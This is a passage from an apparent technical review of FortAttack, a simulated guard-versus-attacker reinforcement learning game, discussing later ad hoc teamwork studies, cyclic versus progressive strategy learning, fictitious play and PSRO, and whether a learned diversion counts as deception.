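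Opportunism is a possibility between a coordinated plan and separate attempts. The lone attacker responds to the fight on the right and takes advantage of it, but the attackers on the right are just trying to get in. This fits the rewards and the shared network better than a coordinated plan does, and unlike separate attempts, it allows the lone attacker's waiting to depend on the situation.

### How to tell the explanations apart

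Researchers can test these explanations on the saved policies without training new ones. They would first define the split attack by a fixed rule, for example that at least three attackers are close to the guards on one side while another stays out of laser range on the other side for a set number of steps. A program could then count how often this happens in a thousand games at each checkpoint, and how often the lone attacker gets in.

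For the next step, one would save the state of the game at the moment when the lone attacker is waiting, and restart from there many times with a single change. Three changes would be informative:

- Remove the attackers on the right, and see whether the lone attacker gets in less often. Attackers also die in ordinary games, so the policies have experience with smaller teams.
- Make the right side look quiet in the lone attacker's input, with the other attackers far back and the guards facing forward. Then see whether its probability of advancing changes. The network has no memory, so one can compute this probability directly from the edited input.
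- Remove the lone attacker from the input of those on the right, and see whether they press forward less. As a control, one would remove a different teammate instead, since any change in the size of the team may affect their behaviour.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Does the lone attacker get in less often without the others? | Does its waiting depend on the fight on the right? | Do the others press forward because it is waiting? |
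|---|---|---|---|
| The left was open anyway | No | No | No |
| Separate attempts | Yes | No | No |
| Opportunism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordinated diversion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the first column would establish a diversion in the sense used here, because the attackers on the right would have caused the opening, whether or not they were trying to help. Only a "yes" in the last column would suggest that they act as decoys. Whether a diversion is also deception depends on what the guards' response has to involve.

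If removing the other attackers lowered the lone attacker's success from 50 to 35 percent, only about 170 restarts per condition would be needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The restarts would have to come from many different games, because repeating one situation would show only what happens in that situation.

Finding out how the tactics originated would require new training runs. Ten runs with different random seeds would take ten to twenty days on a laptop like the one Deka and Sycara used, and would show how regularly the six phases appear and in what order. A second set of runs could reward every attacker when any of them enters the fort. If the split attack became much more common, and the attackers on the right pressed forward more when a teammate was waiting, this would suggest that the original rewards had produced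 opportunism at most.

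## 2020 to 2023: the saved strategies as opponents and teammates

Deka and Sycara were the first to reuse the strategies from their training run. They trained one more guard policy and, for each game, picked its opponents at random from the attacker strategies that had evolved. They call this ensemble training. Unlike the policy ensembles of 2017, whose members all kept learning, these attackers were frozen. With $K$ attacker policies $\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_K$, and $V(\pi,\alpha_k)$ for the guards' expected return against the $k$th, training aims to raise the average

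$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}V(\pi,\alpha_k).$$

The guards' reward rose throughout, as expected against frozen attackers, which can't adapt to what the guards learn. It did not oscillate as it had in the joint run, which suggests that the attackers' learning caused those swings, rather than some instability in PPO. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the training command in Deka and Sycara's repository starts from the guards of checkpoint 2520, which had fewer large changes left to make than a new network.

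Guards can also have a high average while losing most games to one attacker policy. Guards that win 95 percent of games against each of four attacker policies and 20 percent against a fifth still win 80 percent overall. Deka and Sycara report only the average reward, and they report no games against attackers from outside the training set. The repository's example test runs ten games against the attackers of checkpoint 220, which are on the training list. Freezing the new guards and training fresh attackers to beat them would be a harder test.

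Without memory, the guards also cannot work out during a game which attackers they are facing, so they need responses that do reasonably well against all of them.

### Joining an unfamiliar team

Later researchers used the saved policies as teammates as well as opponents. Their subject was ad hoc teamwork, in which a single agent, the learner, has to cooperate with teammates it has never trained with and cannot control. The learner does not know their policies. Many methods therefore assign each agent a type, which stands for whatever determines its behaviour, and infer the type from what the agent does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of type $\theta$ after a series of actions is

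$$P(\theta\mid a_1,\ldots,a_T)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Suppose a guard considers two types of attacker equally likely. At each step, one type stands still with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3. If the attacker stands still for five steps, the odds become $2^5$, or 32 to 1, in favour of the first type. These numbers are invented, but they show how a guard with memory could learn something from an attacker's waiting that FortAttack's original guards could not.

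*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* turned the saved policies into named types. The guards could be random, flash laser, spread-out flash laser, smart spreading or ensemble-trained, and the attackers could be "Sneak" or "Deceive". Deka and Sycara's interpretation of one attack became the name of a standard opponent. According to the paper, the ensemble-trained guards had trained only against the two named attacker types, but the command in the repository lists attackers from all five checkpoints. The released policy may come from a different run, or the paper's description may be simplified.

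Deka and Sycara had told the strategies apart by looking at them. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* also checked whether different types of teammate require different responses in two other games, a hunting game called Wolfpack and a foraging game. A simple learner was trained with one type of teammate and then played with each of the others. No policy did best with every type, not even one trained with all of them. The study reports no such check for FortAttack.

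### How the learner values an action

The method in that study, graph-based policy learning or GPL, has three parts. A recurrent network follows each agent's behaviour and condenses it into a type vector. A graph neural network uses these vectors to predict the probability $q(a^j\mid s)$ of each action by agent $j$. The third part estimates how good a combination of everyone's actions is for the learner, by adding up a term for each agent and a term for each pair:

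$$Q(s,a)=\sum_j Q^j(a^j\mid s)+\sum_{j<k}Q^{j,k}(a^j,a^k\mid s).$$

The learner chooses only its own action $a^i$, so it averages over what the others are likely to do:

$$\bar Q(s,a^i)=\mathbb{E}_{a^j\sim q(\cdot\mid s),\ j\neq i}\left[Q(s,a)\right].$$

For example, an attacker might stay in the line of fire with probability 0.7 and move out of it otherwise. If a hit earns 3 points and a miss loses 0.1, shooting earns an average of $0.7\times3-0.3\times0.1=2.07$ points.

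Summing over pairs keeps the calculation manageable. Ten agents with eight actions each have $8^{10}$ joint actions, which is more than a billion, but the sum needs only 80 values for single agents and $45\times64=2{,}880$ for pairs.

The same networks evaluate all agents, so the learner can learn from what its teammates do. If attackers tend to do less damage after another guard shoots them, the value of shooting an attacker in range rises for every guard, including the learner. Without the pair terms, a learner has to learn this from its own hits, and an untrained guard is more likely to be shot first.

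Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, the extended version of the study, call this the main cause of GPL's success. They found a correlation of 0.85 between the learner's returns and the value that the network assigns to a guard shooting an attacker in range. But they measured it across 100 training checkpoints, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. Comparing GPL with similar learners that lack the pair terms gives better evidence.

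### Teams that change size

These experiments changed the rules of FortAttack. There were at most six agents in training and ten in evaluation, divided equally between the teams. An agent that was shot could come back. If the shooter was at distance $d$, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest possible distances, the agent had to wait

$$w=80\,\frac{d_{\max}-d}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

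time steps, rounded to a whole number. A victim at point-blank range was out for 80 steps, and one halfway along the scale for 40. Shooting all the attackers therefore no longer won the game, and guards had to hold out against attackers who kept returning.

Each agent that entered the game received a random type, but the split attack is a team tactic. If each of three attackers is equally likely to be "Sneak" or "Deceive", all three are "Deceive" in only one line-up out of eight. In most games, therefore, the learner did not face the team that had developed the tactic.

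The learner was always a guard. It received 10 points if the fort held for 200 steps and lost 10 if an attacker got in. It also gained 3 for each attacker it shot and lost 3 if it was shot itself, which ended the game. The table shows average returns in the larger games, with 95 percent confidence bounds over eight training runs.

| Method | Main difference | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| GPL-SPI | GPL, trained with a randomised policy | 16.82 ± 1.92 |
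| GPL-Q | GPL, trained with Q-learning | 14.20 ± 2.42 |
| GNN-AM | Graph network that receives predicted actions as input | 8.12 ± 0.74 |
| GNN | Graph network without predictions | 7.01 ± 1.63 |
| QL | Ordinary network | −3.51 ± 0.60 |
| QL-AM | Ordinary network that receives predicted actions as input | −3.51 ± 1.51 |
| MADDPG | Trained jointly with its own team | −4.83 ± 1.24 |
| DGN | Graph network trained jointly with its own team | −5.98 ± 0.82 |

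A learner that survives, holds the fort and shoots two attackers earns about 16 points, so GPL defended well on average. These returns don't convert into win rates, because hits and deaths also affect them. The 2023 version describes rewards one tenth as large and games of 100 steps but repeats the same returns. On that scale, a return of 16.82 would take more than fifty hits in a single game, so the table must use the larger rewards.

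The graph networks probably lead partly because of how they handle changing numbers of agents. GPL's further lead over GNN-AM suggests that how a learner uses its predictions also matters. But GPL also had an advantage unrelated to its design, because the other methods used settings chosen to suit GPL. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* reports that the researchers did this because they could not get QL to learn FortAttack with any settings they tried.

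Unfamiliar teammates only partly explain why the jointly trained agents did badly. When the agents played with the teammates they had trained with, MADDPG's score rose to 0.03, but DGN's fell to −8.13.

The larger games used the same types as in training, so they tested new team sizes but not new strategies. In a separate experiment, all attackers were of the "Deceive" type, and the learner's teammates were either all smart spreaders or all ensemble-trained guards. GPL again did better than the simpler learners. This experiment is the study's closest test of a defence against the split attack, but each learner had trained with the same types that appeared in the test.

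### A guard with rules and small decision trees

GPL trained on 16 million steps of FortAttack. *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* used only 10,000 recorded examples and a set of written rules. The new agent was one of three guards, and the other two guards and the three attackers followed other policies.

Some rules are facts, such as that an agent cannot be in two places at once. Others are defaults that the agent can drop when its observations contradict them. One default is that attackers spread out. Another is that they do not shoot, which is wrong for the attackers from checkpoint 1600.

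The agent predicts the others' moves with "fast and frugal" trees. Each tree answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an attacker will move left, by checking a few features in order and stopping as soon as one of them settles the matter. A further decision tree combines the answers into one predicted action. At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. It predicts everyone's next action and simulates the result.
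2. It picks out the parts of the arena that need attention.
3. It chooses a goal, such as shooting a particular attacker or covering an open area.
4. It uses the rules to find a plan and carries out the first action.

The examples came from simple policies the researchers wrote by hand. On new examples from the same policies, the trees predicted 85 to 87 percent of actions correctly for three kinds of agent and 60 percent for the fourth. The agent then played alongside and against trained policies it had never observed, from checkpoints 220, 650, 1240 and 1600.

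The guards won more often with the new agent than without it at all four checkpoints. At checkpoint 1600, their share of wins rose from 7 to 16 percent. With 100 games in each condition, this difference is barely significant at the usual 5 percent level. It also doesn't show that the agent saw through the split attack. The agent replaced a guard from a team that nearly always lost, so a competent guard with a different style might have helped as much.

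The baseline for these win rates was a team of only Deka and Sycara's guards. The comparison with GPL, the data-driven method, used shooting accuracy, which is the share of shots that hit an attacker. The rule-based agent was more accurate at the first three checkpoints and about as accurate at checkpoint 1600. But the GPL figures came from the earlier publication, where agents returned after being shot and types were mixed. An agent can also raise its accuracy by passing up difficult shots, even if that lets an attacker through. It is therefore unclear which of the two defends the fort better.

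### Choosing a model during the game

The same two researchers extended the method in 2023. Dodampegama and Sridharan let the agent switch between models of the other players. Each model starts with a score of 100 for each player and loses points when it predicts the wrong action:

$$\text{penalty}=|l_{\text{actual}}-l_{\text{predicted}}|+\frac{|o_{\text{actual}}-o_{\text{predicted}}|}{10}.$$

Here $l$ and $o$ are the player's position and orientation after the action. A model that predicts a slightly wrong orientation therefore loses far fewer points than one that predicts the wrong position. The agent uses the model with the highest score.

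In games where every other player followed a randomly chosen checkpoint, the guards won 55 percent with this method, 47 percent without switching, and 45 percent when every wrong prediction was penalized equally. With 150 games per condition, a gap as large as the one between 55 and 47 percent would arise by chance about one time in six, so these games do not establish that the gain is real.

Dodampegama and Sridharan also measured win rates for each checkpoint in the version with a forest. The two ordinary guards could not see attackers in the forest, but the new agent could, and in one condition it could warn its teammates.

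| Checkpoint | Tactic that had emerged | Guards win with warnings | Guards win without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | Flashing, by guards | 79% | 85% |
| 650 | Sneaking, by attackers | 42% | 41% |
| 1240 | Spreading and flashing, by guards | 46% | 43% |
| 1600 | Split attack, by attackers | 18% | 17% |

The warnings made too little difference to matter in samples of this size. The guards did very well at checkpoint 220 and very badly at checkpoint 1600, which fits the account of the phases. By that account they should have recovered at checkpoint 1240, after learning to spread out, but they won barely more often than at checkpoint 650.

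The smaller teams may explain this. Three guards spread over the full width of 1.6 units must each cover 0.53 units, compared with 0.32 for five. The forest and the replaced guard may also have contributed. Spreading out could therefore have worked well against sneaking in the original game but poorly here.

### Are the strategies distinct, and do defences carry over?

The checkpoints have different win rates, but this does not show that a player could recognise them. GPL's type vectors might separate "Sneak" from "Deceive" attackers, but *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* does not report whether they do. Dodampegama and Sridharan's agent had models only of the hand-written policies, so at best it could identify the one that a trained opponent most resembled. A direct test would be to train a classifier to identify which of the five checkpoints an attacker came from, using short recordings, and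 compare its accuracy with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

The rule-based agent provides the best evidence that a defence can carry over to new opponents, because it helped at four checkpoints it had never observed. But the researchers had written the practice policies to imitate tactics known from FortAttack, and the agent could fall back on its rules when its predictions failed.

Later work on these methods used other games. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) compared a new method with GPL in Wolfpack and the foraging game, and found it better in most cases. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used a simulated household where agents help a human make breakfast, and called their earlier domains "simplistic". Wilson, King and Peterson (2021), in *Evolution of Combined Arms Tactics in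 Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Teams*, cited FortAttack's decoys but evolved their own in a different simulator.

The published win rates for single checkpoints are all for guards and attackers from the same point in training. They cover four of the 25 possible pairings among the five checkpoints. Testing the other 21 would show, for instance, whether the smart spreaders of checkpoint 2520 can still stop the sneaking attackers of checkpoint 650, or only their most recent opponents.

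## Do the strategies build on each other or go in circles?

The untested pairings matter because FortAttack's swinging reward curves fit two accounts of the training. Each phase may have produced a stronger team than all the phases before it, in which case the guards of checkpoint 2520 should hold off every earlier attacker. Or each phase may have beaten only the one just before it, and the guards may have given up a good defence against old attacks to stop the newest. Deka and Sycara take the first view and write of "increasingly complex strategies". But a team's reward rises whenever it learns to counter its current opponents, even if it can no longer beat the previous ones.

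### A small game that never settles

An invented example reduces the contest to two tactics for each side. The table gives the probability that an attack succeeds.

| | Attackers rush the centre | Attackers go round |
|---|---|---|
| Guards block the front | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Guards spread out | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose the attackers rush while the guards block the front, and only 10 percent of attacks succeed. If the attackers go round instead, 80 percent succeed. The guards respond by spreading out, which cuts the success rate to 20 percent. A rush through the centre works 60 percent of the time against spread-out guards, so the attackers go back to rushing. The guards' best response is then to block the front again, which returns both sides to their original strategies.

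Attack success would rise and fall over time, much as FortAttack's rewards did. Someone who stopped watching after three changes of tactic would have seen four different situations, each a sensible response to the one before, and none repeated. FortAttack's six phases could likewise be progress or part of a cycle that had not yet repeated.

PPO doesn't jump from one best response to the next, since it changes a policy in small steps. A standard model of gradual change, the replicator equation, makes a tactic more common in proportion to its advantage. If the guards block the front in a share $p$ of games and the attackers rush in a share $q$, the table gives

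$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(1.1q-0.6),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=q(1-q)(0.4-1.1p).$$

Blocking becomes more common while the share of games in which the attackers rush is above $0.6/1.1$, or about 55 percent. Rushing becomes more common while the share in which the guards block is below $0.4/1.1$, or about 36 percent. Small steps make the cycle smoother, but the two shares keep circling this pair of values without getting closer to it.

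The pair of values is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. If the guards block the front in 36 percent of games and spread out in the rest, a rush succeeds with probability $0.36\times0.1+0.64\times0.6\approx0.42$, and going round succeeds equally often. If the guards always block the front, the attacker's best response succeeds with probability 0.8. Their exploitability is the excess over the equilibrium value, about 0.38. If they always spread out, the best response succeeds with probability 0.6, so their exploitability is about 0.18. Neither formation is the correct final defence, and the best guards choose between them unpredictably, like the players in Littman's grid football.

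This kind of unpredictability may be hard for a team of separate agents to achieve. In FortAttack, each guard draws its own actions. If five guards independently chose the front with probability 0.36, all five would choose the same formation in only about 11 percent of games. To switch formations together, they would need a common cue, such as their random starting positions.

### Separating skill from cycles

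A game is transitive if players can be ranked on a single scale of strength, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any game in a very broad class of two-player games is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Their result requires a symmetric game, in which both players have the same options. The attacker-guard game is not symmetric because the two teams have different jobs, but it can be made symmetric by having each player control both teams and play every opponent twice, once in each role.

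In the invented game, a player is then a pair of tactics, one for its guards and one for its attackers. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the success rate of $v$'s attacks on $w$'s guards minus that of $w$'s attacks on $v$'s guards. The decomposition is

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)+c(v,w),$$

where $f(v)$ is a rating, equal here to $v$'s average result against all four players, and the cyclic part $c(v,w)$ averages zero for every player. The next table follows the players in the order in which the cycle produces them. Each row compares a player with its predecessor.

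| Newer player | Older player | Newer player's result | Part due to rating | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, go round | Block, rush | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Spread, go round | Block, go round | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Spread, rush | Spread, go round | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Block, rush | Spread, rush | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

Every newer player wins clearly, but the last row returns to the first player. In the third row the winner has the lower rating, so a scale such as Elo, which assigns one number to each player, would predict the wrong winner. Balduzzi and colleagues explain the failure of ordinary self-play in the same terms. Self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats its predecessor has also improved against all earlier ones, and this holds only when the cyclic part is small.

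The size of the cyclic part depends on the game and on the players' skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the variety of styles that beat one another in circles. The shape is widest at intermediate skill, because very bad players lose to nearly everyone and the best players have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit.

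One proof shows that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each strategy in the proof uses its opening moves to signal an identity number, and Go leaves enough room for these signals to build a cycle of that length. The two players then look up in a fixed table which of them should win, and play accordingly. Players that deliberately lose to certain opponents are artificial, so the proof establishes that long cycles exist, but not that ordinary training would enter one.

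Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about a thousand game-playing programs for each of several games, had them play each other, and sorted them into layers. The first layer contains the strategies in the Nash equilibrium, the second contains those in the equilibrium once the first layer is removed, and so on. A large layer means that many styles are needed at that level. In the real games they examined, the layers were largest at middling skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar pattern in human games from two online chess servers, where no layer had many more than 50 members. *JiangJun* (2023) also found it in more than 10,000 records of human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

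Unlike these games, FortAttack has two teams with different tasks and rewards that don't cancel out, so the spinning top is only a rough guide. If it does apply, agents trained for a day or two on a laptop are probably past random play but still far from the top. Their tactics would then be in the middle, where cycles are most common. They may also have gained some lasting skill, since guards that aim better should do better against almost any attacker. A mixture of progress and cycling is therefore more likely than either alone.

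### Training against the past

If the latest opponent is a poor guide, a learner can train against earlier ones as well. Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers did this when they met opponents drawn at random from older versions. Fictitious play is an older and more exact form of the idea. At each round, both sides compute a best response to the average of everything the other side has played, and add it to their own average:

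$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{\text{BR}} .$$

If the guards in the invented game start by blocking the front and the attackers start by rushing, the front block makes up only 18 percent of the guards' average strategy after eleven rounds, below its equilibrium share of 36 percent. Its share rises to 50 percent after twenty rounds, then falls to its next low of 25 percent after about forty. The swings shrink because each new round counts for less in the average. The latest best response is still a single predictable tactic, so the guards benefit from averaging only if they play the average, for instance by picking one of their past policies at random for each game.

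Equal weights are wasteful when some old policies are useless. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more general procedure, policy-space response oracles or PSRO. It repeats four steps:

1. Play every saved policy of one side against every saved policy of the other and record the average results in a table.
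2. Compute from the table how often each side should use each of its policies.
3. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the collection.

The methods discussed so far differ mainly in the second step. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent, which is still learning, gives ordinary joint training, as in FortAttack. Weighting all saved policies equally gives fictitious play. Using weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table gives an older algorithm called double oracle.

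Double oracle solves the invented game in two rounds. The guards start with a front block and the attackers with a rush. In the first round, the attackers add going round, while the guards add nothing because they have no better answer to a rush. In the second round, the guards add spreading out to counter attackers who go round. The table is now complete, and its equilibrium is the 36 and 55 percent mixture that fictitious play was still circling after forty rounds.

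With neural networks, however, adding a policy takes a whole training run, which finds only an approximate best response. The table also grows with each policy, and ten policies per side require results for 100 pairings. Lanctot and colleagues also point out that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture has no experience of situations the mixture never produces, so they gave every saved policy a minimum probability of being chosen.

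The collection also has to be large enough. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their samples of existing players. They started with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with a player that beat the group on average, always choosing the weakest such player to make the test harder. Small groups went in circles in every real game, but above a critical size, nearly all runs reached the strongest players. In an artificial, purely cyclic game, no group size helped.

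Balduzzi and colleagues compared several of these methods in Colonel Blotto and a smoother relative of it. In Blotto, two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas, and the higher bid wins each area. Self-play did worst in both games when they counted only its final agent. When they kept all the agents it had produced during training, it did slightly better in Blotto than fictitious play and a version of PSRO based on the Nash equilibrium. Some of the benefit therefore comes from keeping old policies, even without a better choice of training opponents. The best method overall trained each useful agent against opponents it already beat or tied with, which encouraged the agents to specialise.

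FortAttack's ensemble training, in which new guards trained against the saved attackers, resembles the guards' half of a single round of fictitious play. Continuing would mean training new attackers against all the saved guards, including the ensemble guards, and then repeating the process for both sides.

### What the remedies achieve in practice

The guarantees for fictitious play and double oracle apply to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In FortAttack, teammates also have partly separate rewards, so the guarantees might not hold even for a perfect implementation. Experiments on related games give mixed results.

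The most favourable results come from *DiffFP*, in which Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) combined fictitious play with policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. In one of their games, a version of Lowe and colleagues' physical deception task, they tested policies against opponents trained separately with three rival algorithms. The DiffFP cooperating agents won 75 to 79 percent of games against the rivals' adversaries, while the rivals' cooperating agents won 50 to 63 percent against the DiffFP adversary. But all four algorithms trained inside fictitious play, so the comparison supports the new type of policy and doesn't show how much fictitious play contributed.

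The racing experiments also show that low exploitability estimates can be misleading. Two of the rival algorithms appeared to reach low exploitability, yet one drove in loops without getting anywhere and the other often left the track. Researchers usually estimate exploitability by training an opponent to exploit the policy. A poorly trained opponent misses weaknesses and makes the estimate too low, so a low estimate is convincing only if the opponent is known to be good.

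In robot football, *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) reports that an attacker trained by fictitious self-play against a range of past defenders learned to choose between passing and running alone, depending on how the defender reacted. A team needs more than one response like this in a game where strategies go in circles.

Fictitious self-play failed in a 2026 game in which a drone with a limited battery guards several targets and must return to base to recharge. The attacker cannot observe the battery level but can infer from the drone's movements when it will have to leave. With independent learners, the share of attacks that the drone stopped fell from about 0.25 to about 0.09 during training. A neural version of fictitious self-play improved for a while and then collapsed. A calculation that did not depend on learning put the achievable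 level of security at about 0.7 with an ample battery and at zero below a certain capacity.

The fall from 0.25 to 0.09 shows that the defender did worse, but it doesn't prove that the strategies went in a circle. The attacker may have learned faster, or the drone's learning may have become unstable. Testing the late attackers against early versions of the drone would help distinguish these explanations. If the early drone stopped them more often than the late one did, the drone would have lost something useful. The work also left open whether the drone could learn to disguise its recharging times.

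A larger study of simulated drones found no clear benefit from PSRO. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained a swarm of 25 drones to reach a target defended by six opposing units. One version trained against a fixed, scripted defence. Another trained with PSRO, random communication failures and a requirement to follow changing mission priorities. Jiang then froze each swarm policy and trained a new defender to exploit it. The defender's average reward was −0.39 against the first swarm and +0.24 against the PSRO swarm, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.31 over 20 episodes.

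A higher reward for the exploiter means a more exploitable swarm, so the difference was unfavorable to PSRO. Jiang concludes that the two values are not clearly separated. Twenty episodes can show how one trained exploiter performs, but not how much the result would vary between training runs. Jiang reports repeated runs only for other experiments.

The comparison also gives little evidence about the effect of PSRO on its own. The full system almost never completed its mission, while the simplest learned version succeeded in 23 to 35 percent of episodes. A version with changing priorities but no PSRO did almost as badly as the full system, which suggests that the priorities caused much of the failure. The exploiter also trained for only 80 updates, which may have been too few to find the swarms' weaknesses.

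An earlier measurement showed a roughly tenfold advantage for PSRO, but both swarms had learned from a faulty reward to stay away from the target. The advantage disappeared when Jiang corrected the reward. Exploitability is therefore hard to interpret unless the policy also performs its task.

### The table that FortAttack lacks

One could test which account fits FortAttack by playing the attackers from each of the five saved checkpoints against the guards from each, under the original rules with five players on each side. This is the first step of PSRO and needs no new training. With 400 games in each of the 25 pairings, the standard error of a win rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between two pairings would stand out fairly clearly. With so many comparisons, though, one should repeat any surprising result with fresh games.

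The two accounts predict different results in the pairings between old and new teams.

| Pairing | If strategies build on each other | If each beats only the last |
|---|---|---|
| Guards of 2520 against attackers of 220 and 650 | They win at least as often as any earlier guards | Some earlier guards do better |
| Attackers of 1600 against guards of 220 | They get in at least as often as the attackers of 650 | The attackers of 650 do better |
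| Guards of 1240 and 2520 against attackers of 1600 | The guards of 2520 win more often | The guards of 2520 win more often |

The first row is the most informative. The guards of checkpoint 2520 cover a wide region, and if that leaves the centre thinly defended, the simple approach of the earliest attackers might succeed against them. The guards of checkpoint 220, who stood in front of the fort and fired continuously, might stop the same attackers more often. The last row can't help distinguish between the two accounts, because under both, a new defence should work against the attack that prompted it.

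Better shooting could hide such a reversal, because late guards that shoot more accurately may beat old attackers despite a worse formation. Recording where attackers enter the fort and how many shots hit would help separate changes in tactics from better execution. One could also combine each checkpoint's results in both roles, as in the invented game, and calculate how much of its success is explained by a general rating and how much is cyclic.

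Neither Deka and Sycara's paper nor the later FortAttack studies discussed above contain this table. Dodampegama and Sridharan report win rates for single checkpoints, but only with guards and attackers from the same checkpoint, so the guards' decline between checkpoints 220 and 1600 could mean that the attackers improved or that the guards got worse. They also report games with random mixtures of the saved policies, as does *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, but those results don't show how any one pairing fares.

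A table without reversals would still not prove steady progress. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a policy that seems worse than another in every observed pairing may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing. For example, rock looks useless to someone who has seen only rock and paper. Five checkpoints from the turning points of one run are a small sample, so they could miss part of such a cycle.

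One would therefore also freeze the guards from checkpoint 2520 and train new attackers against them. If the new attackers succeeded by rediscovering the sneaking seen at checkpoint 650, that would be strong evidence that the strategies go in circles. If they needed a tactic that no saved attacker had used, the guards would at least have kept their defences against the old tactics.

The table would be useful even if it revealed cycles. Its equilibrium would show how often a team should use each saved guard policy. One could then pick a single policy at random, with those frequencies, for all five guards at the start of each game. This would give them the common cue that separately acting guards lack. The attackers would no longer know in advance which formation they would face, although they could still respond once the guards began to move.

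## Is a learned diversion deception?

Deka and Sycara write that the guard whose attention weights they plotted at checkpoint 1600 did not know "it was being deceived by the clever attackers". Calling the attackers deceptive goes beyond calling them unpredictable, since a team that picks its formation at random is hard to predict but gives its opponents no false information. Deka and Sycara do not define deception, and researchers who do define it disagree. Some look mainly at the effect of the behaviour, some require that the victim hold a false belief, and some also require that the deceiver acted in order to cause that belief.

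### What the definitions require

The functional standard comes from the study of animal signals. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) adopt it in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field. In their version, a signaller sends a signal, which may be an action, a statement or a silence. The receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so.
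- The action is a reasonable response to the receiver's belief.
- The belief does not match what the signaller itself believes.

Researchers can apply this standard without first establishing that a machine intends anything, but its last two conditions still depend on beliefs. Without those conditions, the standard would be too broad, covering any well-timed dodge, such as the wrestler's sidestep.

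*AI Deception* also lists three signs that a misleading signal is a strategy rather than a lucky error. The signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. The survey's definition of deception sets intent aside, but it describes feints as cases in which systems "deliberately display false intentions".

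Under the belief-based standard, a victim is deceived if it ends up believing something untrue. This is narrower than everyday usage. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing a hidden-role game, counts hiding information as deception, along with false claims and talk that invites a wrong belief. But a victim that lacks information need not believe anything false. The robots that stopped lighting up near food left the others uninformed. As far as the results show, the agents in the 2017 physical deception task did the same to their opponent.

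The strictest standard is intentional deception, which *AI Deception* summarises as deliberately trying to make someone accept a false proposition. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) applies this standard to learning agents, requiring that the deceiver act in order to cause the false belief. Under the paper's test, roughly, an agent intended an effect if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the effect been guaranteed anyway. The test concerns an agent's choices, not its inner life, so a program trained by reinforcement learning could pass it.

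### An opponent that counts past moves

To apply a belief-based standard to a machine, one has to decide what its beliefs are. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, choose a simple answer: the victim believes that its opponent's past moves predict the next one. Two players meet for $T$ rounds. The victim counts how often the other player has used each action and picks the response that would have done best against that record:

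$$b_t=\arg\max_b\sum_{i<t}u^B(a_i,b).$$

Here $a_i$ is the opponent's action in round $i$, and $u^B$ is the victim's payoff. The opponent can behave one way until the counts build up, and then switch. Ahmadi and colleagues compare this to a pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money.

They measure deception against an honest alternative, in which the player announces a fixed mixture of actions and sticks to it. If $\alpha^*$ is the best mixture to announce and $b^*$ the victim's best response to it, the deception bonus is

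$$\max_{a_1,\ldots,a_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u^A(a_t,b_t)-T\,u^A(\alpha^*,b^*).$$

The invented game from the previous section shows how such a bonus arises. Guards who count past attacks will block the front whenever more than about 55 percent of them were rushes, and spread out otherwise. Attackers who know this can always use the tactic that beats the coming formation. They go round a front block, which succeeds with probability 0.8, and rush a spread-out line, which succeeds with probability 0.6. Each choice pushes the share of rushes back towards 55 percent, so over many games the attackers succeed at a rate of

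$$0.55\times0.6+0.45\times0.8\approx0.69.$$

With an announced mixture the attackers could reach only 0.42, so the bonus is about 0.27 per game. The guards hold a false belief, since they expect the record to continue and it never does. But the attackers give up nothing to create that belief, because they make the best move available in every game. A large bonus can therefore result from the guards' predictability as much as from the attackers' cunning.

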